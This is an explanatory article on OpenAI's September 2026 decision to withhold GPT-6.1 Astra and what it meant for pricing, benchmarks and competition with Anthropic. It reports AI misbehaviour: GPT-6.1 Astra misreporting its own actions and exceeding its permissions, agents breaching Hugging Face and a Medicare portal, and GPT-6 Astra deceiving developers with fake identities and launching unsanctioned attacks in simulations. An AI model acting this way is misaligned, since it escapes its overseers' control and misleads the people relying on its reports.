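# How OpenAI's Withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra Affected Competition Among AI Companies

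## The frontier companies and their models in September 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a large language model it had planned to put on sale in October. The model had regressed on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend and is honest about its own actions. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) lists five new models that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic released between 22 and 29 September.

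People who worry about AI safety have long feared that a company that holds back will only lose its customers to a competitor that doesn't. That fear is also an argument against holding back at all. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra offers a rare chance to test it against real companies, but the test requires care because prices and rankings were already changing before OpenAI announced anything.

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Three companies matter most here: OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), and Google (which makes Gemini). People and firms subscribe to their apps, such as ChatGPT, while developers connect their own software to a model through an API (application programming interface) and pay by the token, a fragment of text that averages a little less than a word. Input tokens, such as those in a question or a document,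 cost less than output tokens, which include the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Customers can usually choose how much the model reasons through a setting called "effort", which can change the bill fourfold.

### What each company sold

OpenAI names its model levels after things in the sky. At the start of September, it was still selling the GPT-5.6 generation, in which Sol was the top level, with Terra and Luna below it. GPT-6 added a new level, Astra, above Sol.

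Anthropic's model levels are Sonnet, Opus, Fable and Mythos, in rising order of capability or restriction. Fable and Mythos are closely related. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with unusual limits on what users can do, and Mythos 5 as the version that can break into software previously thought secure. Only selected organizations can use Mythos. Before the price cuts of late September, Sonnet 5 cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, Opus 5 cost $5 and $25, and Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50.

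Google's position is harder to judge. OpenAI's September comparisons included only one Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, from the line that Google sells mainly on speed and price, and its results varied widely. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, it scored 73.8%, just behind GPT-6 Astra at 74.1% and well ahead of Fable 5.1 at 67.4%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model must finish long and varied jobs through the command line, it scored 19.1% to Astra's 57.9%. No Google model was among the top six in the main independent ranking early in the month, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was.

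### How to tell who is ahead

That ranking is the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score from Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent firm that runs the same tests on models from every major company. Version 4.3, introduced in early September, combined ten tests. According to the firm's announcement, work by agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) made up 30% of the score, coding 20%, general knowledge and document reading 30%, and scientific reasoning 20%. A different choice of tests or weights can change the order of the top models. Some of the questions are also public, so a model may have been trained on them. The firm has been raising the share of the score that rests on private questions or answers for this reason, but it was still only 45% in v4.3. The headline scores also come from runs at maximum effort, which is well above the default setting for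 Anthropic's customers, for example.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a Coding Agent Index, which covers only programming. It tests each model together with the program that drives it, so Astra runs inside OpenAI's Codex and Fable 5.1 inside Anthropic's Claude Code. The scores therefore reflect both the model and the program, which may not matter to a buyer who gets the two together but makes it harder to tell whose model is better.

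List price per token is a poor guide to what customers pay, because some models need far more tokens than others for the same job. Astra and Fable 5.1 had identical list prices, but at maximum effort Astra wrote about 27,000 output tokens per Intelligence Index task and Fable 5.1 about 78,000. At $50 per million output tokens, that is roughly $1.35 against $3.90. With input and everything else included, Artificial Analysis put the average cost per task at $3.26 for Astra and $7.63 for Fable 5.1. Cost per task is the better measure, but these figures apply to Artificial Analysis's own tasks. The ratio will be quite different for a customer who sends the same long instructions thousands of times, because the companies steeply discount repeated input. ChatGPT subscribers do not pay token prices unless they use up their allowance.

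The companies are ultimately competing for revenue, but it is the slowest measure to respond. A firm that has built its software around one supplier does not switch the week a rival takes first place, so a change in September may not affect revenue until months later, when its effect is hard to separate from that of other events. Revenue figures are also hard to compare without knowing how each company counts sales made through other companies. It can count the full price the customer pays or only its own share. OpenAI sells Astra both directly and through Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic sells through both of those and through Google, which therefore has some stake in a rival's success.

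### GPT-6 Astra arrives

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organizations and then, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users and developers. It cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two and a half times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol and the same price as Fable. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about new models, saw Astra as OpenAI's direct competitor to Fable.

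OpenAI called Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and supported the claim with a long table of benchmark scores. Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments on its own.

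GPT-6.1 Astra's score on the test depends on the harness, the program that passes the test to the model and returns the model's moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the default harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, for about $19,000. As Willison explained, OpenAI's harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long sessions, so the model can build on what it has already worked out. OpenAI says these settings match real use and do not target this test in particular. That seems fair, since a customer would want them switched on. But they make it hard to compare Astra with Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in the same table, because the table doesn't show what Opus 5 would score with similar help.

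Independent results on launch day were much less favorable. Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index as it then stood, no better than GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points below Fable 5.1. Opus 5, Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.3 also scored higher. On the Coding Agent Index, Astra scored 67, which was 2 points above GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 point below Opus 5. It tied with Fable 5 at less than half the cost per task. To its credit, OpenAI included most of these figures in its own table.

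Astra led most of the rows in OpenAI's table but came about fifth in the outside index, mostly because the two used different tests. OpenAI chose the tests in its table, and several were internal ones that nobody else can run. Astra was strongest at mathematics, security and long computer tasks. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows that run across many applications, it scored 41.4% against 31.4% for Fable 5.1. The index did not test security or research mathematics. It did include Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions on which OpenAI reported 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Fable 5.1. It also included GDPval-AA, a set of realistic tasks from 44 occupations, on which Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have stopped too soon, since it took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1.

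Test conditions account for some of the rest. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions about what clean, mergeable code looks like. The company says it did not tune these instructions for the test.

By 9 September Artificial Analysis had moved its index from v4.1.1 to v4.3, bringing forward changes it had planned for a later edition. These included a harder Terminal-Bench and the replacement of a test of banking tasks with AutomationBench. Astra was the best in the world at both. Under v4.3 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first at 53, and Astra, which had no lead over GPT-5.6 Sol under the old version, now led it by 6 points. Astra and Fable 5.1 also tied on the Coding Agent Index, at 62. The models were the same as the week before, so a change of tests alone can erase a lead of four or five points. The same caution applies to every ranking that autumn.

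OpenAI also promoted Astra as well behaved. Its models had earlier broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. With that incident in mind, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a very hard or impossible task and checks whether it strays outside its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, strayed 48% of the time, while Astra never did. In another internal test, of misbehavior while operating a computer, Astra misbehaved in 2.4% of cases and Fable 5.1 in 9.5%. OpenAI ran both tests itself, and its announcement acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The company had set itself a public standard, and less than four weeks later it had to admit that Astra's successor fell short of it.

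### Two launches on 22 September

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna about an hour later according to Willison, or 90 minutes later according to Last Week in AI. Training and testing two models takes much longer than that, so at most OpenAI timed or priced the releases with Anthropic in mind. Willison described the releases as a new price war.

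Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) said that the model performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work and costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. The list price fell by only 20%, to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reported that the 40% figure was Anthropic's estimate for typical workloads, based on the model needing fewer tokens to finish a job. *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), an analysis by the small technology site Digital Matters, attributed most of the remaining saving to Anthropic lowering the default effort from high to medium. At medium effort, Opus 5.5 matched the best score of Opus 5 for a little over a fifth of the cost. At maximum effort, it used about 119,000 tokens per task, compared with 73,000 for Opus 5, and cost more to run.

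At maximum effort, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* shows a score of 58 at $5.98 per task. On this measure, "the level of Fable 5.1" understated the model's performance, and it cost customers 60% less per token than Fable.

"With fallback" means that Anthropic's safeguards can pass a request that touches on cybersecurity from Opus 5.5 to the weaker Opus 4.8, and that they send flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 tried to get around the boundaries set for it 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that in tests of the model as an agent, with the extra production safeguards switched off, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model Anthropic compared.

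OpenAI's two releases were cheaper models for everyday work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) reports that Sol's price fell from $4 to $2 per million input tokens and from $20 to $10 per million output tokens, while Luna's fell from $0.20 to $0.10 and from $1.20 to $0.50. OpenAI attributed the cuts to better caching (reusing work on repeated input) and to running the models more efficiently. It said that Sol beat Opus 5 on AutomationBench at 9% of the cost per task and came within about a point of Fable 5 on DeepSWE at roughly 80% lower cost. Opus 5 had been superseded about an hour before these comparisons appeared.

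In *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs*, Franzen (2026) wrote that both models improved on their GPT-5.6 predecessors in benchmarks but remained weaker than Astra. However, the one independent measurement available at launch, reported in Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026), found Sol's capability flat and Luna's slightly lower than before, which suggests that OpenAI had mainly cut its prices.

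### Why price can beat first place

A price cut of that size can help a company more than a few points on an index. At September's list prices, a job that uses 100 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens costs $2,000 on Astra or Fable 5.1, $800 on Opus 5.5, $400 on GPT-6 Sol and $20 on GPT-6 Luna. These figures are a rough guide, because the models would not use the same number of tokens in practice, but no plausible difference in token use would close the hundredfold gap between Astra and Luna.

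These bills had begun to strain customers' budgets. *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5 balancing high performance with lower costs* (2026), an article on the trade site Techstrong, reports that Uber and other large firms used up their 2026 AI budgets within four months and that their executives wanted clearer returns. A manager in that position looks for the cheapest model that does the job reliably, and several models could reliably sort invoices or fix routine bugs. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, moved most users on default settings to Opus 5.5 the day it came out, so they did not have to choose a model.

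Having the best model still matters to some buyers. Anthropic cited a tester who used Opus 5.5 to convert 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, a job that would have taken a team of engineers weeks. Tokens cost very little compared with those engineers' salaries, so a buyer with such a job will pay for whichever model is most likely to finish it. Withholding a new flagship should therefore hurt a company most with customers whose work is hard and valuable, and much less with everyone else, so long as its cheaper models keep improving. OpenAI presented one such cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the day after it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra.

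### What the companies already kept back

Partial withholding was normal well before September. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because of its cybersecurity capabilities. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Launches Opus 4.7 AI Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to test new cyber safeguards on less capable models first, starting with Opus 4.7, while Mythos Preview stayed restricted. Fable 5 later became the first Mythos-class model available to the public. University of Georgia's *Anthropic opens most powerful AI model to public with safeguards* reports that the unrestricted version, Mythos 5, went to organizations that already had access to Mythos models.

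By late September, Anthropic was relying less on withholding whole models. Opus 5.5 equaled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test in its system card, but Anthropic still sold it to the public, with filters to block dangerous requests. For the time being, the company made those filters broader than it would like, accepting that they would block some harmless work.

OpenAI did much the same with Astra. The model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. During testing, it found and used two previously unknown software flaws. The public version reviewed code and helped patch it, but refused to write a working attack to prove a flaw was real. OpenAI planned to relax this restriction over the following weeks for defenders in a program called Daybreak.

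In all of these cases the danger was that a person would misuse the model. A company can manage that risk by choosing its customers or blocking certain requests, and still sell everything else. A model that deceives its users or exceeds its permissions is a problem for every customer, including well-meaning ones, so there is no obvious group to sell it to. The earlier cases are therefore weaker precedents than they look. Customers had learned from them to expect limits on what a frontier model would do, but neither company had lost a flagship model's sales because of those limits.

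### The standings on 27 September

By the eve of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had held first place alone for five days. The score for Opus 5.5 comes from v4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index and the others from v4.3. At least two tests changed slightly between those versions, so the 5-point lead is approximate. A month later, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to v5, which kept only four of the tests unchanged. Astra still cost much less per task than the other two models in the top three. GPT-6 Sol is missing because it has no comparable score, but if it really was no more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, it belongs next to that model near the bottom of this list.

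| Model, at maximum effort | Company | Intelligence Index | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | $4 / $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 53 | $10 / $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 | $10 / $50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 51 | $5 / $25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 50 | $10 / $50 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 48 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 47 | $4 / $20 |

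## What OpenAI withheld and what it released instead

On the evening of Monday 28 September, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex within days or weeks, but dropped the plan after its own researchers raised safety concerns during testing. OpenAI confirmed the decision within hours. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same day, and on 29 September OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol at its developer conference in San Francisco.

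### What had got worse

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas and was not reliable enough to release. It was more deceptive, in that it did not always tell users accurately what it had done or left undone. It was also worse at "scope authorization", OpenAI's term for staying within the task and permissions a model was given. GPT-6.1 Astra would continue a task without asking the user, and it sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

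Each fault makes the other more dangerous. Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix an error on a website, and the fix requires a database the model has no permission to open. If the model opens it anyway, the programmer can undo the damage as long as the model reports what it did. If the model's summary leaves that step out, the programmer may not find out for weeks.

Jain was comparing GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, which never strayed outside its permitted target in OpenAI's own test. A successor that strayed in 2% of cases would have regressed on that test but would still be far better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. The word "regressed" therefore does not establish how GPT-6.1 Astra compared with older models, or with those of Anthropic and Google.

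### What had got better

According to Zeff, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at completing hard tasks without human help. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model had also improved on "model laziness", which is what developers call it when a model stops early or skips the tedious parts of a job.

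This would have been a valuable improvement. GPT-6 Astra may have lost points on office work by stopping too soon, and a more persistent version might have won some of them back. How many is anyone's guess, since outsiders could not test the model. (The ARC-AGI-3 scores of 62.7% and 99.9% belong to GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had.)

Jain mentioned the gain in persistence and the failures of scope and honesty in the same sentence but did not say that one had caused the other, though it would not be surprising if it had. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for finished tasks. If the reward depends only on the result, a model gains nothing by stopping to ask for permission and may gain something by falsely claiming to have finished. Such training could make a model more persistent but less trustworthy.

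OpenAI could have kept the model's persistence and made it ask for approval before every outside action. But GPT-6.1 Astra's main attraction was that it needed less supervision, and constant requests for approval would have removed much of that benefit. The requests also would not have made the model's reports more honest.

### Why the decision came in September

Stanciuc reports that one of OpenAI's agents gained access to Australia's Medicare portal in June, and that OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face in July. OpenAI then suspended tool-use training for its most capable models. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, joined Dario Amodei of Anthropic and others in calling for the industry to slow AI development.

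After all this, a flagship that exceeded its permissions would have been unusually embarrassing for OpenAI, particularly as it had just advertised GPT-6 Astra as the most aligned model in the world. The training pause may also have made the problem harder to fix by October, because teaching a model which tools it may use probably requires training it with tools. However, neither Jain's statement nor Stanciuc's article connects the pause to GPT-6.1 Astra.

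The conference made the timing even tighter. Developers who came to San Francisco on 29 September would have wanted to know what was coming next, and OpenAI had already told them that it would not be GPT-6.1 Astra.

### What customers lost

After withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra at the same price and still presented it as its most intelligent model. No customer lost existing access, but customers did not get the upgrade they would otherwise have received in October.

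Early coverage differed on whether that upgrade would ever be released. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) described a cancellation, whereas *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) suggested that the model was likely to be delayed. A business choosing a supplier may wait if it expects a better Astra in three weeks, but it has more reason to try a rival now if it does not know when the next one is coming.

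OpenAI described something closer to a cancellation. Zeff reported that the company would instead work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be more capable than GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI could drop this version without discarding the base model, which comes from the first and largest stage of training and can be used to make several versions. If the faults arose in later training, OpenAI could keep the most expensive part of its work and redo the rest. It would then lose some months of sales at the top of the market but relatively little of its investment.

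Those months came at a bad time for OpenAI. Claude Opus 5.5 already led the Intelligence Index by about 5 points, Sonnet 5.5 entered it in second place, and OpenAI had just withheld the model most likely to close the gap.

### GPT-6.1 Sol

On 29 September, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheap model much better than the week-old GPT-6 Sol it upgraded. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* says the new model nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at coding, computer use and professional work for a fifth of the price per token. Sharing a version number with the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra does not make it a smaller version of that model.

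Independent tests largely supported the claim. Artificial Analysis placed GPT-6.1 Sol 1 point below GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. The costs below are averages per index task at maximum effort.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost per task | Points below GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $3.26 | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.72 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $1.05 | 5 |
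| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $1.99 | 6 |

This upgrade added four points to Sol's score, whereas the one on 22 September had added only one. The largest gain was 12 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests long command-line jobs. GPT-6.1 Sol also gained 5 points each on Humanity's Last Exam and GDPval-AA, the test of office work on which GPT-6 Astra had disappointed.

On programming, it did best at the second-highest effort setting, where it scored 1 point above GPT-6 Astra on the Coding Agent Index for less than 15% of the cost per task. At maximum effort it scored 3 points lower. More reasoning does not always help, and gaps of a point or two between models mean little because changing the effort setting can shift a score by more than that.

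GPT-6.1 Sol cost 31% less per task than GPT-6 Sol, even though the list prices were the same and it wrote 10–30% more output tokens, so the saving must have come from input. An agent resends much of the same material to the model at every step, including its instructions and working files, and the discounted price of this "cached" input fell from $0.20 to $0.10 per million tokens. An agent that rereads 100,000 tokens at each of 50 steps processes 5 million tokens of repeated input, which costs $5 on GPT-6 Astra, $1 on GPT-6 Sol and $0.50 on GPT-6.1 Sol.

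GPT-6.1 Sol was less impressive on factual reliability. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, its accuracy rose by 8 points, and its hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly, fell from 60% to 54%. Jain described a different problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, false reports about the model's own actions, and a model can have one problem without the other.

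Paying subscribers could use GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex and ChatGPT Work but not yet in ordinary chat, and developers could use it through the API, according to AI Watch's Japanese news report *OpenAI、Astra並み性能を5分の1の価格で実現した「GPT-6.1 Sol」をリリース* (2026). OpenAI also introduced "Ultrafast" versions of both GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so it was still improving its existing flagship as a product.

OpenAI also found a new use for its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. On 29 September, it added an appendix to the model's safety documentation about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model (OpenAI, 2026). Nobody watches an always-on agent all day, so its owner depends on it to stay within its permissions and report accurately on what it has done. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would have been especially serious in such a product.

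### A cheaper model that competed with Astra

GPT-6.1 Sol made OpenAI more competitive with Anthropic on price. Opus 5.5 still scored about 6 points higher on the Intelligence Index, but at maximum effort it cost $5.98 per task, more than eight times as much as Sol. Customers with routine work had little reason to leave OpenAI because it withheld Astra, a flagship they had never used.

But GPT-6.1 Sol also competed with GPT-6 Astra. Based on Artificial Analysis's costs per task, a developer who moved a job from Astra to Sol would pay OpenAI about 78% less, so OpenAI would have to sell about four and a half times as many tasks to earn the same revenue. Had GPT-6.1 Astra come out in October as planned, it might have restored a clear gap between Astra and Sol and given customers a reason to keep paying Astra's prices. Without it, OpenAI was charging five times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra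 as for GPT-6.1 Sol, although Astra was only slightly better on many tasks.

This makes it hard to tell from OpenAI's sales that autumn how much the decision cost the company. A fall in revenue from Astra could mean that customers had left for Opus 5.5 or that they had switched to OpenAI's own GPT-6.1 Sol. Only the first would be a gain for Anthropic, and not all of that gain would be due to the withholding, because Opus 5.5 was already ahead of Astra and cheaper per token before 28 September.

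### Use inside OpenAI

A company can stop selling a model but keep using it internally. AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and look for errors, so a better model can help build its successor. GPT-6.1 Astra would suit this work well because its strength is finishing difficult tasks without help. If OpenAI's staff kept using it, the company lost sales but kept this advantage, and its rivals gained customers at most. If the staff stopped using it, OpenAI also developed its next models somewhat more slowly, which could matter much more in the long run.

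Jain addressed safety inside the company only in general terms. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants its development of models to be safe whether they are "in the company" or with users. OpenAI could meet that standard for internal use either by closely supervising GPT-6.1 Astra or by switching it off.

Laboratories have good reason to be careful with such a model. If it reports results from an experiment it did not run, researchers may build those false results into the next model. An agent with access to a company's code and computers can also do more damage than one in a customer's chat window. Close supervision reduces these risks but takes up some of the time the model would otherwise save.

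The suspension of tool-use training may have slowed OpenAI more than withholding GPT-6.1 Astra did, because withholding affects one finished product, while a pause delays whatever the training would have produced. The size of the difference depends on how long the pause lasted and how much of the company's training it covered.

### First reactions and the question of publicity

Reactions in the first few days could provide very little evidence of lost business. Someone who announces online that they are switching to Claude may have been planning to anyway, and may keep paying for ChatGPT too. Developers who comment on a launch are closer to the spending decisions, but they tend to be the people who most want the newest model, and their employers often have contracts that last longer than a month's rankings. Cancelled subscriptions or a shift in API use would be much better evidence.

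Share prices are even more indirect. A chipmaker's share price depends on how much computing power investors expect the whole industry to buy. If it falls after news like this, investors may expect safety problems to slow every AI company, rather than OpenAI to lose customers to Anthropic. Chip shares also move for many reasons unrelated to either company.

The announcement can also be read cynically, as advertising. It let OpenAI tell the public that it had a model more capable than anything it sold, that it was responsible enough not to sell it, and that even better models were coming. Jain gave the Journal an interview, and the company had a new product to launch the next day. Citing safety would also be a convenient way to drop a model that was disappointing for some other reason, since no outsider could check.

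I would expect an advertisement to be more flattering, though.

Gangwar reported in a headline that the model "lied, cheated, and accessed apps without permission", less than four weeks after OpenAI had promoted its predecessor's good behavior. Zeff presented the decision as one of the clearest signs yet that misbehaving agents could hold back the whole industry, which a company would not want its investors to read. Jain also described specific faults that would worry any business considering giving an OpenAI agent access to its systems.

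The two readings are compatible, since OpenAI may have found a real problem and then sought some credit for how it handled it. The suspicion is weaker because the company gave up something of value. It went into October without a new flagship while Anthropic held the top two places on the Intelligence Index.

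## The argument that Anthropic could hold back in return

After OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic could spend October winning over OpenAI's customers or hold back a model of its own. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, argued that OpenAI's decision had left Anthropic in a strong enough position with Opus 5.5 to reciprocate by withholding Opus-level and Mythos-level models. Customers would presumably keep the models they already had and wait longer for the next upgrade.

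Mowshowitz had wanted this kind of restraint for a while. Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Pick Your Poison*, which predates the decision, covers his views on why modest prudence may not be enough and why companies need to pace frontier development. Others in the industry made similar arguments. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described the decision as part of a broader push to slow increasingly autonomous systems until safety measures catch up.

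Reciprocal restraint means that one company holds back a model or slows down because a rival has done so. The case for Anthropic doing this assumes that it was in the lead, that a leader loses little by waiting, and that when one company holds back, another loses less by doing the same.

### How much room Anthropic had

Anthropic did lead, by about 5 points on the Intelligence Index, and some customers had noticed. In *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, written on the day of the announcement, the software developer Reece (2026) expected the news to disappoint people who had switched to Opus 5.5 for its price and near-Fable quality. Those people had therefore switched before they knew that GPT-6.1 Astra was not coming.

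It is less clear how much revenue a company would lose by waiting. A leader's new model partly replaces its old one, and customers who upgrade bring in extra revenue only if they use the new model more or pay a higher price for it. A good model can also keep its users for months. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* that he was still mostly using Opus 5.5 on 3 December, after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. This is only one user's habit, but Mowshowitz reviews each major release.

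On the other hand, leads at the frontier are short, and a company that is a few weeks ahead would lose its lead if it waited a few months. In June, Anthropic's Mythos was waiting for permission from the US government, which then cleared it for select companies. Reece (2026) thought this had cut Anthropic's perceived lead by a couple of weeks, perhaps bringing Mythos's release into line with GPT-5.6's.

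Anthropic also had investors to think about. On 2 September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic might publish the prospectus for its first public share sale as early as the following week, while OpenAI was at an earlier stage. Anthropic was trying to loosen some safeguards on Mythos and Fable, while OpenAI was speaking more soberly about safety. A company about to sell shares wants to show growth, so waiting would hurt Anthropic more that autumn than at most other times.

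OpenAI held back a model that had failed its tests, but Anthropic may not have had such a model to withhold. Franzen reported that Opus 5.5 behaved better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure in Anthropic's automated audit of roughly 2,000 scenarios. If its successors did as well, Anthropic would have to withhold models with no known fault purely to slow the race, which is much more to ask of a company than not selling a model it considers unreliable.

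### Jackson's objection

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, a 29 September article in the AI newsletter Transformer, Jackson (2026) gave several reasons to doubt that reciprocity would happen, although he did not discuss the idea itself. He thought OpenAI deserved a fair bit of credit for the decision, but he worried that a private company was making it.

Having the best model on the market is worth a lot of money, and users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson thought Anthropic might want to take advantage of the delay. He expected even less restraint from the companies further behind, and said Google, SpaceXAI (which makes Grok) and Meta had huge incentives to push past safety concerns and release their latest models.

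Those companies were still releasing models. Willison noted that Grok 4.7 and MiMo v2.6, the latter from the Chinese company Xiaomi, both came out the day before Opus 5.5. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hold back, all of these companies would be free to catch up.

Recent events also support Jackson's view. After Anthropic announced in April that it was keeping Mythos Preview from the public, OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* described GPT-5.5 as similar to Mythos Preview, if slightly worse, at carrying out a cyberattack. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Later, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), around the time Anthropic was trying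 to relax its safeguards. One company's restraint did not visibly lead the other to hold back in either case, though neither was a clean test of reciprocity because nobody had proposed a truce.

Jackson also doubted that OpenAI was fit to judge its own models. The company had repeatedly failed to secure them internally, and when its agents accessed Australian government medical data, it apparently did not tell officials for weeks. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI kept on sale, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and sent malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed to recognize that it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk,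 who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the behavior concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets that it had stated were real.

Jackson's remedy is a regulatory framework that lets governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Governments already had some say in these decisions in 2026. When GPT-5.6 became generally available, Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* remarked that the only important question about a new model had lately been whether the Trump administration would allow anyone to use it. But case-by-case permission falls well short of a framework with published tests, and OpenAI still had to make this decision itself.

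A legal requirement has a large advantage over reciprocity because it applies to the trailing companies as well. But legislation takes months or years, whereas Anthropic could have delayed a model the next morning. American law would also have limited reach over Chinese companies, although that may matter less than people assume, because DeepSeek itself said its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier. A person could support both, with voluntary restraint first and a law later. The disagreement is over whether voluntary restraint could last long enough to be useful.

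### A worked example

A simple game helps show what that depends on. The payoffs below are illustrative, not estimates of either company's profits. Each cell gives Anthropic's payoff first and OpenAI's second for one round, which is one generation of flagship models.

| | OpenAI holds back | OpenAI releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Anthropic releases** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

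Whatever OpenAI does, Anthropic does better in that round by releasing. It gets 5 instead of 4 if OpenAI holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if OpenAI releases. OpenAI is in the same position, so both release and get 2, although each would get 4 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The premise that one company's restraint reduces what another loses by holding back is true here, but it only partly supports the argument. Anthropic loses 2 points by holding back if OpenAI releases and 1 point if OpenAI holds back, so OpenAI's restraint halves the loss but doesn't eliminate it. It also allows Anthropic to get the payoff of 5 by releasing, which is the temptation Jackson has in mind.

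Holding back can be the better choice if the game repeats. Suppose each company holds back until the other releases, and then releases in every later round. If Anthropic releases first, it gets 5 points instead of 4 in that round, but 2 instead of 4 in every later round. Let *w* be the weight Anthropic gives to each round relative to the one before. The later losses then add up to 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is stable if these losses are at least as large as the 1 point gained, which requires *w* to be at least one third.

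One third is harder to reach than it sounds, because *w* reflects both patience and the chance that there will be another round worth playing. It falls if a company thinks the next release could settle the contest, or if its managers need good sales figures by a certain date. Anthropic had such a date. It filed for its share sale in the last week of October (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #192*).

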